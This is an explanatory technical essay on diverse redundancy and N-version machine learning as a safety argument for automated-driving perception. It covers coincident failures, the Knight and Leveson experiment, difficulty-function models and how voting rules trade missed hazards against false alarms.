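# Diverse Redundancy and N-Version Machine Learning as a Safety Argument

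## What the argument claims

Diverse redundancy means giving the same safety task to two or more components that differ in design, so that a mistake in one need not make the whole system fail. Nuclear engineers protect reactors with layers of control and shutdown systems that differ in function and construction. Researchers tried the idea on neural networks for character recognition in the late 1990s, and a small literature on it has appeared since 2019 under the name N-version machine learning. Some developers of self-driving cars now base part of their safety claim on it. They argue that several different networks or sensors, checked against each other, will rarely all be wrong at once, and do not try to show that any one network is correct.

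A car can use a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians, and brake automatically when a collision is imminent. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for an experimental system of this kind, lists two hazards that come from the network: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking", where the car brakes for nothing. Either can kill. Production cars do not yet brake for pedestrians reliably. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reports that cars of the 2025 model year had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving large carmakers until September 2031, two years longer than planned, to meet a stricter braking standard.

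Suppose the developer has to show that the network misses no more than one pedestrian in 100 million encounters. Testing alone would take longer than any project lasts. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why proof is no more promising. Engineers trust conventional safety software because they understand in near-complete detail how it works, but they have no such understanding of a network tuned by experiment on a large set of examples. Some methods can guarantee that a small change to an image will not flip a network's output, but these have worked only on systems much simpler than a car's object detector, and a stable output can still be wrong. A simple guard without machine learning, such as one that brakes for any obstruction ahead, is easier to vouch for, but its interventions are crude. Bloomfield and Rushby then turn to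 diversity as the one remaining approach that "might provide hope".

### The argument in steps

A *version* is one of several programs or trained models built to do the same task. A *channel* is a complete path from sensor to output that can do the task alone. Two networks that read the same camera are two versions but not two channels, because mud on the lens would block the view of both. A *voter* combines the outputs of several versions or channels into one output. *N-version machine learning* means running several different models, or one model on several different inputs, and combining the outputs during operation. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that a system fails when an input requires it to act, here when a pedestrian is in the car's path.

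With those terms the argument is short:

1. Each channel fails rarely.
2. The channels fail on different inputs.
3. The voter works.
4. Therefore the system fails far more rarely than any one channel.

If two channels each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and either channel can trigger the brakes, the car fails to brake only when both miss the same pedestrian. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. For n independent networks, each with failure probability p, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) gives the probability that all n fail as pⁿ.

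The argument appeals to developers because they can test each channel separately, to a target that a real test fleet can reach. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, estimated that this would take about 10⁵ test examples per sensing system instead of 10⁹. Weast (2020), writing for Intel, made the same case in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*. He proposed one channel with only cameras and another with radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), each able to drive the car alone and each failing once in 10,000 hours. He multiplied the two rates to get one failure in 100 million hours, and estimated that 100 vehicles could demonstrate each channel's rate in a few months. Mobileye still uses the argument commercially, stating on its website that splitting perception by sensor type makes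 the probability of missing a critical object the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it.

Weast's calculation in hours depends on an unstated assumption about how long a failure lasts. Two independent channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours will both fail within the same hour about once in 100 million hours. Counting in seconds instead changes the result by a factor of 3,600, so it means little without a stated failure duration. Probability of failure on demand avoids this problem because both channels face the same demand, such as a pedestrian, at the same moment.

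### Independence carries the weight

Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities assumes that the channels fail *independently*, meaning that one channel's failure does not change the probability that another fails. Taken literally, "the channels fail on different inputs" would mean that the system never fails. Independent channels do sometimes fail on the same input, but only as often as expected by chance.

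*Diversity* is the difference between versions or channels that is meant to make them fail on different inputs. It is something engineers put into a design, whereas independence is a fact about how the finished channels fail, and the one does not guarantee the other. When two or more versions or channels fail on the same input, that is a *coincident failure*. *Error correlation* is the correlation between the yes-or-no events "model A is wrong" and "model B is wrong", and zero means independence. Write it as ρ. For two channels with the same small failure probability p, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* derives a joint failure probability of about

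ρp + p².

With p at one in 10,000, a correlation of 0.01 makes the system fail about a hundred times as often as it would if the channels failed independently, because it adds 10⁻⁶ to a failure probability of 10⁻⁸. To stay within a factor of two of the independent figure, ρ must be no larger than p, so the limit on correlation tightens as the channels become more reliable. Even at ρ = 0.01, though, the pair fails only about a hundredth as often as either channel alone.

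Mobileye's 2017 paper allows two sensing systems to fail together up to c times as often as they would by chance, for some constant c. This is more careful than assuming perfect independence, but somebody still has to show that c is small, and in the example just given it is about 100.

Correlation often has a *common cause*, meaning one condition or defect that makes several channels fail together. Clothing can be such a condition. The German motoring club ADAC tested the emergency braking of six cars in the dark, and Hesse (2026), in *ADAC-Studie*, reports that all six recognised an adult in an ordinary safety vest in time. Other reflective clothing exposed serious gaps. The club's press release, *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026), names work clothes and children's clothes, and n-tv's *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* (2026) describes cars "from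 BYD to Tesla" that braked too late or not at all. The test covered whole cars rather than channels of one system, so it gives no value for ρ. But an engineer who combined two such systems from different makers would have no grounds for assuming that their misses on a dark road were unrelated.

### What the voter can and cannot do

The voting rule determines which hazard the extra channels protect against. A *1-out-of-2* system acts if at least one of its two channels signals for action, and a *2-out-of-3* system acts if at least two of its three do. If the channels fail independently and each misses one pedestrian in 10,000, the 1-out-of-2 system misses one in 100 million. The 2-out-of-3 system misses about three in 100 million, because any of three pairs can fail together, but it does not brake for a false alarm from a single channel. The 1-out-of-2 system brakes for every false alarm from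 either channel, so it brakes unnecessarily about twice as often as one channel alone.

A braking decision has a default when two channels disagree, but a distance measurement does not. *Mitigating potential deviations*, guidance by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov published by the University of York, describes an experimental self-driving golf cart that measured distance with both a lidar and a stereo camera. Two readings cannot form a majority, so the engineers trusted the lidar and used the camera to check it.

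Combining outputs can also introduce new failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona although its sensors had been detecting her for several seconds. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the car kept switching between sensors and between labels ("vehicle", "other", "bicycle"), and its tracker never determined where she was heading. When every version is wrong about the same object, no voting rule can recover the right answer. Nagao and Machida (2026) use that fact in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* to set an upper bound on what any voter can achieve.

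### Identical copies and different designs

The simplest form of redundancy uses identical parts. If a processor burns out, a second one of the same model takes over. This guards against random hardware faults, which occur independently in each unit. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) analyses combinations of this kind, using constant failure rates of one per 100,000 hours for each sensor and one per 10,000 hours for each microcontroller.

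Identical copies of a system don't protect against a design fault, because every copy contains the fault and gives the same wrong answer to the same input. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the 2003 North American blackout as a case where backup systems without diversity failed in the same way as the primary ones. Software engineers responded to this problem with N-version programming, which means independently producing two or more "functionally equivalent programs from the same initial specification", according to a 1977 definition quoted in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (Machida, 2019). A 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson showed that separately written programs still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

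A trained model, like a program, repeats its error if it is run twice on the same image. Machida points out that a network's output, unlike that of most programs, is so sensitive to its input that the same network may succeed on a second picture of the same scene taken from another angle. He calls this *input diversity*, and calls the use of different networks *model diversity*. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of inputs, and is also wrong on the second view in 40% of those cases. By his formula, it is wrong on both views 8% of the time, which is much lower than 20% but twice the 4% that independence would give.

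Diverse versions do not replace spare hardware either. If two different networks run on one chip, both stop when the chip fails. A designer who wants to protect against both random hardware faults and mistakes in design or training has to address each separately.

### How a trained model differs from a written program

Programmers work from a specification, and their faults are mistakes in implementing it or gaps in the specification itself. A model learns from examples, and its errors, as Machida notes, come mainly from the training data and the learning algorithm. No specification defines which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian, so nobody can check the network against one. An assessor looking for common causes of error among models would start with the training data, just as they would start with the shared specification for programs.

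N-version machine learning and N-version programming also differ in cost, though less than they once did. The old objection to N-version programming was that several teams cost too much for an uncertain gain. *N-Version Programming for ML Components* (Gujarati, Gopalakrishnan and Pattabiraman, 2020) answered that a new version of a trained model takes extra computing but no extra programming, and envisaged running hundreds of versions side by side. AI coding agents have since made new versions of conventional programs cheaper too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) had agents write the program from the Knight and Leveson experiment in 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the results passed the acceptance test. Lower costs make it easier to have many versions of either kind, but do not in themselves make the versions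 fail on different inputs.

A more fundamental difference is how much error developers consider normal. Gujarati and colleagues observed that engineers measure the reliability of programs in "nines" (99.9%, 99.99% and so on), while an accuracy of 75 to 90% was common for neural networks in 2020. Programmers expect to remove the faults they find, whereas model developers expect some rate of error on new inputs and retrain to reduce it. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that retraining can raise average performance while adding new failures, so an overlap measured between two models holds only for the versions measured.

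An error rate per image is also different from a probability of failure on demand, because the camera takes many pictures as the car approaches an object. Weast asks whether a detector that identifies an object in 59 frames out of 60 has failed in any sense that matters for safety. Often it has not. But multiplying the error rates of successive frames is not valid, because whatever hid a pedestrian in one frame is usually still there in the next.

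### Where the argument sits in an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a top claim, such as that the car will not hit pedestrians more often than some agreed rate, and divides it into smaller claims until each can be supported directly by evidence such as test results or analysis. The diversity argument is usually in the middle of this structure. It supports the claim that perception as a whole rarely misses a pedestrian, and its premises need support from lower-level claims or evidence. Tests can provide evidence of each channel's failure rate, and a voter written as ordinary software can be verified with ordinary methods.

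Bloomfield and Rushby call multiplying the channels' failure probabilities "simplistic" and hold that there is no feasible way to validate that the channels fail independently. To confirm by observation that two channels fail together only once in 100 million demands, a developer would need about as many tests as the argument was meant to avoid. They also see no strong reason to assume independence beforehand, because some scenes are hard to interpret and may defeat every channel. They accept that a developer can gain modest confidence in independence and can detect signs that it is absent. In their scheme, diverse perception therefore provides only weak assurance, and it is used to make interventions by a conventionally engineered backup rare.

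ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, relies on the same premise. It grades how rigorous development must be on a scale from A to D, called the *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* or *ASIL*. Under *ASIL decomposition*, developers can build each redundant element to a lower level than the whole requires, provided the elements are sufficiently independent. They can divide validation targets in a similar way, so that each channel has a less demanding target to meet. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) finds that in most cases this option suits only parts of a system, because a fully independent channel for something as complex as emergency braking is typically neither affordable nor desirable. Most real channels will therefore share something, and the safety case has to specify what they share and how often it makes them fail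 together.

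## Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers who used N-version programming tried to keep the versions from sharing anything except the specification. In 1977, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis conjectured that independent programming efforts would greatly reduce the probability of identical faults in two or more versions. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes the full development process that grew from this idea, in which separate teams work under isolation rules, with protocols for any communication between them and explicit requirements for diversity.

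The conjecture is about faults, meaning mistakes in the program text. Multiplying failure probabilities requires independent *failures*, which is a stronger condition, but advocates of the method tended to conflate the two. Some relied on independent failures to argue that developers could test two versions against each other on huge numbers of inputs without working out the right answers, since the two would hardly ever agree on a wrong one. Others argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, and one proposal even involved buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. Real systems already used the method. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways ran two to control signals around Gothenburg, turning the lights red if the results differed.

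### The 1986 experiment

These examples come from Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students wrote 27 versions of one program in Pascal, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads simulated radar echoes, computes 240 intermediate yes-or-no values, and then decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson counted a version as failing on an input if it crashed, or if its launch decision or any of the 240 other values differed from those of a reference program, which had already run several million test cases.

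They told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions only by email. They rewrote the specification to remove ambiguities that an earlier experiment had exposed. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before they accepted it. They used a different set of tests for each version so that a shared set would not filter out the common faults.

They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs, which they estimated was equivalent to about twenty years of operation. Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure probability was 0.0007, and the worst version failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

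To test independence, they took each version's observed failure rate pᵢ and computed the probability P₀ that no version fails on a given input, which is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). They also computed the probability P₁ that exactly one fails. What remains, P = 1 − P₀ − P₁, is the probability that two or more fail on the same input if their failures are independent. Over a million inputs this comes to about 127 coincident failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. On 551 of those inputs exactly two versions failed, on 343 three failed, and on two inputs eight of the 27 failed at once. With K coincident failures in n inputs, the test statistic is

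z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

which came to 100.51. A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

By the same counts, two versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, averaged over all 351 possible pairs. That is about 36 times the 0.36 in a million expected if versions failed independently. But a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, so a 1-out-of-2 system made from a random pair would still have failed about 54 times less often than one version.

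Individual pairs could be much worse than this average. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine version failed on every one of them too, although their programmers worked 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other. A 1-out-of-2 system made from those two versions would have been no more reliable than the Virginia version alone.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one forgot to check for 180. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs. The specification did not cause the mistake, which has little to do with programming.

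Versions that share a fault don't always fail on the same inputs. Four versions compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. This fault made each version fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs. Other failures coincided because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined this pattern in a follow-up. An assessor who finds no common mistake in the code of two versions therefore still doesn't know how often they will fail together.

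### Avizienis's criticisms and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, attacked the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson quote the attacks and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The main charge was that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", with no imposed standards, a short acceptance test and a specification of only six pages. The critics conjectured that rigorous development would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. They pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, in which teams wrote six versions of a flight-control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

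Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA researchers had published no failure rates and had not tested independence, and that counting identical faults was no substitute for either. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to differ. Shimeall and Leveson had studied eight versions and found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused correlated failures. One plausible reason is that test writers overlook the same cases as the programmers.

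The strongest evidence in the reply is a NASA-sponsored replication in which four universities produced 20 versions, using a development method close to UCLA's and with Kelly among the investigators. Its results were also inconsistent with independent failures. This greatly weakens the claim that better discipline would have produced independent failures, though discipline may still reduce the number of faults.

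Joseph also argued that a voter delivers a wrong result only if the versions agree on the *same* wrong answer, so versions that fail in different ways do less harm. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that delivers no answer has also failed. Who is right depends on the system. Railway signals can turn red when two programs disagree, so there a detected disagreement is much better than an undetected error. But when the only possible outputs are "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", versions that are wrong about the same input always give the same wrong answer.

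Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to one small problem, for which the programs were between 327 and 1,004 lines long and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. They advised against using N-version programming in life-critical systems when the justification is a calculation that assumes the programs fail independently, but they did not claim that the technique doesn't work.

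### The difficulty function

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, published a year before the experiment appeared in its final form, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why programs written independently need not fail independently. They considered all the programs that developers might write for a given specification, each with some probability of being written. For an input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails on x. Later authors call θ the *difficulty function*.

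If we draw two programs independently, each fails on a given input x with probability θ(x). Both fail with probability θ(x)², because neither draw influences the other. This is the strongest form of independent development, since on any given input the failure of one program gives no information about whether the other fails.

In operation nobody knows in advance which input will come next. Write E[·] for the average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. A single version then fails with probability E[θ], and two versions fail together with probability E[θ²]. By the definition of variance,

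E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The second is zero if θ is the same for practically every input, and positive otherwise. So whenever some inputs are harder than others, a pair of versions will on average fail together more often than if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never communicated.

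Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.001, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.1. The average failure probability of one version is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109.

If failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 0.0109², or about 0.00012. The actual probability is

0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0010,

which is 8.4 times as high. The excess arises because a failure is evidence about the input. Once the first version has failed, the probability that the input is a hard one rises from 10% to about 92%, and the probability that the second version fails rises from about 1% to about 9%. In terms of error correlation, the pair has ρ ≈ 0.08.

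Adding more versions widens the gap. In this example, three versions fail together with probability 0.0001, which is 77 times the figure for independent failures. Nearly all the coincident failures occur on hard inputs, where each added version fails one time in ten and so reduces the system's failure probability only tenfold. A calculation based on the average failure probability would predict a reduction of about 92 times for each version.

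Eckhardt and Lee worked through several assumed distributions of difficulty, since nobody had measured one. In the first, about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, the hardest inputs cause 10% of versions to fail, and a single version fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴. With majority voting, five versions reduce the failure probability about a hundredfold, whereas the independence formula predicts a reduction by a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below 10⁻⁹ would take seventeen versions, not the five that the formula predicts.

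Adding versions can also make majority voting less reliable. If more than half of all possible versions would fail on an input, adding versions makes the vote on that input more likely to be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee give examples in which the system's failure probability first falls as versions are added and then rises, in one case ending above that of a single version. A 1-out-of-n system does not have this problem, because it needs only one correct version.

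Versions fail dependently because some inputs are harder than others, not because inputs are hard overall. If every input defeated 10% of versions, two versions would both fail on one input in a hundred, but their failures would still be independent. The harm is greatest when failures are concentrated on a few very hard inputs. In an example from *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a single version fails with probability 0.0058 and two versions both fail with probability 0.0037, about 110 times what independence would give, so the second version barely helps.

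### Methods with opposite weaknesses

In Eckhardt and Lee's model both versions come from the same population, so what is hard for one is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this restriction. A project can require its teams to use different languages, design techniques or test methods, a practice known as *forced diversity*. Programs developed by method A then have a difficulty function θ_A, those developed by method B have θ_B, and a version of each kind will fail together with probability

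E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Here the covariance replaces the variance. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For that it is not enough that the methods differ. On the inputs where A is weaker than usual, B has to be stronger than usual. The earlier example shows how demanding this is. Let each method find 10% of inputs hard, with the same values of θ as before, but let the two sets of hard inputs overlap only in part:

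| Share of one method's hard inputs that are also hard for the other | Probability that both versions fail | Relative to independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0010 | 8.4 times |
| Half | 0.00051 | 4.3 times |
| One tenth | 0.00012 | equal |
| None | 0.00002 | about one sixth |

Two methods that share only half of their hard inputs fail together four times as often as independence predicts, even though most engineers would consider them very different. To fail together less often than independent methods would, they must share fewer than a tenth of their hard inputs, which is less than they would share by chance.

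Forced diversity also has to act on whatever makes an input hard. A programmer who forgets that three points in a line can form an angle of 180 degrees will forget it in any language. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, AI-written versions of the same program spanned three languages and still produced 429 coincident failures, when about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently. Developers seldom know enough about the strengths and weaknesses of their methods to target the source of the difficulty. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way of justifying an assumption of negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller had found a positive correlation between difficulty functions in data from the Knight and Leveson experiment, and a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately seeded errors.

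Mixing methods is usually sensible even when the covariance is positive. The probability that a mixed pair fails together cannot exceed the geometric mean of the probabilities for an A–A pair and a B–B pair. If A–A and B–B pairs are about equally likely to fail together, a developer loses nothing by mixing the methods and will normally gain. If B is much worse than A, however, a mixed pair may fail more often than two versions built with A. Littlewood and Miller also found no simple rule for the best mixture in a 2-out-of-3 system, where using different methods can make failure more likely.

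### What diversity still gained

Experimental data do not support rejecting diverse software altogether, although later researchers have often cited the 1986 result as a reason to do so, particularly in the United States. When Knight and Leveson combined their versions into 2-out-of-3 systems, the average failure probability fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004, and in the NASA experiment it fell from 0.006 to 0.0002. Littlewood and colleagues report that in every controlled experiment they knew of, multiple-version systems were more reliable on average than single versions, and sometimes much more so.

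Diverse systems are more reliable only on average, and some of the 2-out-of-3 systems in the 1986 data were considerably less reliable than some of the single versions. Because a developer builds only one system, the average is a reason to choose a diverse design at the start of a project, but it is little evidence about whether the finished product meets its target. The experiments also don't settle whether the money would have been better spent on a single version. In one experiment with professional programmers, a second version masked about 70% of the failures of the first, for roughly twice the cost. Achieving the same gain with one version might have cost more, because each further improvement to a single program becomes harder to find and worth less as testing goes on.

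Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340, although certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777, reasoning that keeping teams apart would restrict communication between software and system engineers, and that this communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements. Both companies used diverse processors. None of the diverse systems that Littlewood and colleagues reviewed had a reported catastrophic failure caused by software design, but this is weak evidence for software diversity because well-made single versions rarely fail either.

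Bloomfield and Rushby object that nobody can feasibly validate independence. Butler and Finelli had already raised this objection for life-critical programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They judged the subjective arguments for independence too weak for engineers to adopt it as an axiom.

### From programs to training runs

Eckhardt and Lee's population of programs was hypothetical, but a developer can produce a population of trained models by repeating a training procedure with different random seeds. The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, so each run draws a model from the same distribution. θ(x) is then the share of training runs that produce a model that is wrong on x. Given the data and the procedure, runs with separate seeds are independent draws, whereas nobody can guarantee that two teams of programmers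 work independently.

The main result therefore also applies to neural networks. A pedestrian half hidden behind a van at night is harder to detect than one crossing an empty road at noon, so two networks from separate training runs will on average miss the same pedestrian more often than they would if their failures were independent. This average is over all such pairs, and a particular pair may do better or worse, as with the programs.

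A developer of neural networks can also estimate the variation in difficulty, which a project manager in the 1980s could not. If k out of n models fail on a test input, k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)) estimates θ² for that input, and its average over the test set estimates E[θ²]. The figure of 13 in a million for pairs of Knight and Leveson's programs is this average. The estimate holds only for inputs like those in the test set, and only for failure rates high enough to show up in a set of that size.

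Training runs typically share much more than programmers do. Anything that stays the same from run to run affects θ, including the images, the labels and any layers taken from an existing network. If the training data contain no wheelchair users, θ may be close to 1 for many images of them, in which case more runs with different seeds will not help.

Collecting a separate data set for each model makes the models less likely to fail together. Let θ_D(x) be the probability that a model trained on data set D fails on x. Two models trained on the same randomly collected data set fail together on x with an average probability of E_D[θ_D²], where E_D is the average over possible data sets. With separate data sets, the probability is (E_D[θ_D])². The difference is the variance of θ_D across data sets. Separate data sets remove this part of the probability of joint failure, but not the part that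 comes from some scenes being harder than others however the data are collected.

Networks that differ in architecture, training data or sensor correspond to Littlewood and Miller's methods A and B, and only measurement can show whether their difficulty functions differ enough. Developers can also go further than the teams of the 1980s by training or selecting a second network to succeed where the first fails. Neither model covers this case, because both assume that developers produce the two versions without reference to each other. The pair may fail together less often than the models predict, at least on inputs like those used to train or select the second network.

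Eckhardt and Lee doubted in 1985 that one correlation coefficient could describe how versions fail together, because the probability of a shared failure changes with the input. The overall probability of a shared failure therefore depends on the mix of inputs. If winter doubles the share of hard scenes in the worked example from 10% to 20%, the probability that both versions fail also doubles, from 0.0010 to 0.0020, although neither version has changed. Gujarati and colleagues used a single number for diversity in their calculations. They divided each network into a part that is the same in all replicas and a part that varies, with a fixed "diversity percentage" for every pair, but left open whether real networks can be divided like this.

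## Choosing what to run in parallel and how to combine the outputs

Two versions can differ in the model, in the input, or in both. Machida compared these options in 2019. For example, a car reading a traffic light can run two different models on one camera image, one model on images from two cameras, or two different models that each have their own camera. Each arrangement also has a three-version form: three models on one image, one model on three images, or three models with an image each. Machida assumes that a two-version system fails only if both versions are wrong, and that a three-version system, which votes by majority, fails if at least two are wrong.

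### How the arrangements compare

Let f₁ and f₂ be the error probabilities of the two models, numbered so that f₁ is not the larger, and let E₁ and E₂ be the sets of inputs on which they are wrong. Machida measures the overlap between the models as

α = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / min(|E₁|, |E₂|),

where the bars count the inputs in a set. This is the share of the better model's errors that the other model also makes. For one model with two inputs he uses β, the probability that model 1 is wrong on the second view x₂, given that it is wrong on the first view x₁.

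Two models given the same input both fail if that input is in both error sets, which has probability αf₁. One model given two inputs fails on both with probability βf₁, as calculated earlier.

When each model has its own input, model 1 fails on x₁ with probability f₁, and we then need the probability that model 2 fails on x₂. Machida splits this into two cases. With probability β, model 1 would also have failed on x₂, and model 2 then fails with probability α. With probability 1 − β, x₂ is an input that model 1 gets right. Such inputs make up 1 − f₁ of the total, and the inputs on which only model 2 is wrong make up f₂ − αf₁. Both versions therefore fail with probability

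f₁ [αβ + (1 − β)(f₂ − αf₁)/(1 − f₁)].

With Machida's example values of f₁ = f₂ = 0.2, α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the results are:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Both versions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, one input | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 |
| One model, two inputs | 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Two models, two inputs | 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.6 × 0.125) | 0.055 |
| Independent errors, for comparison | 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.04 |

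Machida's paper ends with a simplified formula for two models on two inputs, which gives 0.06 here. That formula omits the factor (1 − β)/(1 − f₁), which equals 1 only when β = f₁, so the full expression is the one to use.

The full expression also shows when a second camera helps. If the two models' errors overlap only as much as chance predicts (here, α = 0.2), both two-model arrangements fail with probability 0.04, whatever the value of β. If the errors overlap less than that, giving each model its own camera makes the system worse. Separately trained models usually overlap more than chance predicts. In that case, two equally accurate models with two cameras are at least as good as either alternative. A University of Tsukuba announcement of Machida's later work also describes this combination as the most stable way to improve reliability under generally assumed conditions.

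The figure of 0.055 is probably still too low. The derivation assumes that if model 1 gets the second view right, that view is typical of the inputs it gets right. In the example, this gives model 2 an error probability of 0.125 on that view, below its average of 0.2. But the second view shows the same scene that model 1 got wrong in the first view. If the first image was dark, the second is dark too, and model 2 is more likely than usual to fail on it. A developer who has both cameras can avoid the problem by counting the scenes in which both versions are wrong instead of calculating the figure from α and β.

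### When two versions disagree

All these formulas treat the system as successful if either version is right. But if one model outputs "red" and the other "green", the system can detect only that they differ, not which is right. It therefore needs a safe reaction to disagreement, such as treating the light as red.

In the example with two models on one input, both are wrong on 10% of inputs, exactly one is wrong on 20%, and both are right on 70%. The formula gives a reliability of 90%, but 20 of those percentage points depend on how the system reacts to disagreement. If no safe reaction exists, as may be the case for a steering command at speed, a second version can reveal an error without helping the system avoid its consequences.

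*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) measured how often this happens on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The voter accepted a digit only if two networks agreed on it. On its own, a simple fully connected network was wrong on 1.60% of the images, and a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, was wrong on 0.42%. They agreed on a wrong digit for 0.19% of the images and disagreed on 1.58%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on less than 0.01%.

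The pair therefore more than halved the convolutional network's undetected errors, but gave no answer for about 1.6% of the images. A stronger partner would have been a better choice. When Doran and Reif paired the convolutional network with another that differed only in numerical precision, the two agreed on a wrong digit almost as rarely as the first pair, for 0.21% of the images, and disagreed on only 0.46%. When one network is much weaker than the other, much of the disagreement that looks useful comes only from the weaker network's errors.

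### Missed hazards and false alarms

Emergency braking is a simpler case because the designer can decide in advance which output prevails if the channels disagree. A 1-out-of-2 system brakes if either channel signals it, whereas a 2-out-of-2 system brakes only if both do.

Suppose each channel misses 1% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of empty scenes. The table gives misses per million pedestrians and false alarms per million empty scenes, first for independent channels and then for channels whose errors overlap. In the overlapping case, any second channel repeats 20% of the first channel's errors, and a third channel repeats half of the errors the first two share.

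| Rule | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, overlapping | False alarms, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1-out-of-2 | 100 | 1,999 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| 2-out-of-2 | 19,900 | 1 | 18,000 | 200 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 298 | 3 | 4,000 | 400 |

With independent channels, the 2-out-of-3 rule reduces misses by a factor of 34 and false alarms by a factor of more than 300. With this modest overlap, both factors shrink to 2.5, which is a small gain for two additional channels. The 1-out-of-2 rule still reduces misses fivefold, but it nearly doubles the false alarms. A car passes through far more empty scenes than scenes with a pedestrian in its path, so even a low false-alarm rate can mean frequent needless braking.

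The relative importance of misses and false alarms depends on the vehicle. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) lists avoiding unjustified emergency braking as a separate safety goal from recognising people and obstacles on the track. A developer with such a goal cannot choose a rule only because it has the fewest misses.

### Majority voting can do worse than the best model

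If P₁₂ is the probability that versions 1 and 2 are both wrong, and P₁₂₃ the probability that all three are, a majority vote among three versions fails with probability

P₁₂ + P₁₃ + P₂₃ − 2P₁₂₃.

The last term is needed because an input that all three versions get wrong is counted in each of the three pairs. Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, applied this formula to three very different kinds of model trained on handwritten digits. A convolutional network was wrong on 1.09% of the test images, a random forest (a large set of decision trees) on 2.93%, and a support vector machine (which separates the classes with a boundary) on 2.96%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong on 0.15%. With the measured overlaps, the error rate was 1.93%, worse than the convolutional network alone.

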